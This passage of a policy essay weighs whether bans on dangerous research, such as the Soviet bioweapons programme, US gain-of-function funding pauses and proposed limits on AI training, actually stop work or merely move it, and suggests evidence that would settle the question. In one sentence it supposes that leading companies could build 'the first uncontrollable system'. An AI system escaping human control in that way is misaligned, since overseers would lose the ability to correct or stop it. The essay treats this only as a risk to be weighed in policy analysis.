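The record also tends to overstate the success of bans, because it includes only the secret projects that somebody discovered. The Soviet programme had dozens of facilities, yet outsiders had only suspicions of it for 14 years after the convention came into force. A small laboratory would be easier to hide, though it could also do less. A lack of known violations is therefore weak evidence of full compliance.

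AI resembles these cases in that few organisations can afford to train the most capable systems. It differs in demand, because companies can sell each more capable model. It is also harder to ban only the dangerous work. A chemist can make useful mirror molecules without coming close to a mirror bacterium, but the training that makes an AI system better at programming or science may also make it more dangerous. A ban on superintelligence sounds narrow, but inspectors would have to stop work well before that point, which would mean forbidding products that many people want. Those who propose limiting training by counting chips accept this consequence.

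It is unclear what the model implies for AI, because all its quantities may be large. The leading companies may build the first uncontrollable system, so *C* could be high even if they are relatively careful. Other developers learn from their methods and models, which suggests a high *s*. But the leading companies' models also help defenders find security flaws before attackers do, so *d* could be high too. People who think the main danger comes from these companies have reason to support even a leaky ban, but anyone who mainly fears criminals with copied models has reason to worry about losing the defences.

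### Evidence that would decide it

Researchers could start by studying past bans. From 2014 to 2017, the United States withheld funding for some experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and the 2026 policy provides another case. If bans only move research, publications on the forbidden topics should fall in the United States and rise by a similar amount elsewhere. If the worldwide total falls, the ban has stopped some of the work. This method would miss secret projects, but it would show whether the open research they learn from had shrunk.

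Historians would need records from inside a secret programme to estimate *s* directly. The archives of the three closed Russian laboratories could show how often Soviet scientists relied on foreign publications, and whether their work slowed when American weapons research ended. Governments could also test how well they would detect a new programme by paying a team to place suspicious but harmless orders with laboratory suppliers and counting how many suppliers report them.

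For AI, it would be most useful to measure how much followers slow down when the leaders hold something back. Suppose the leading companies stopped publishing their methods and delayed new models by six months. If their rivals also fell about six months behind their expected progress, the rivals had been relying heavily on the leaders, and a ban on the leaders would slow everyone. If the rivals kept the same pace, *s* would be close to zero, and Merkle's warning would apply to AI unless the leaders' own systems were more dangerous than the attacks their defences prevent.
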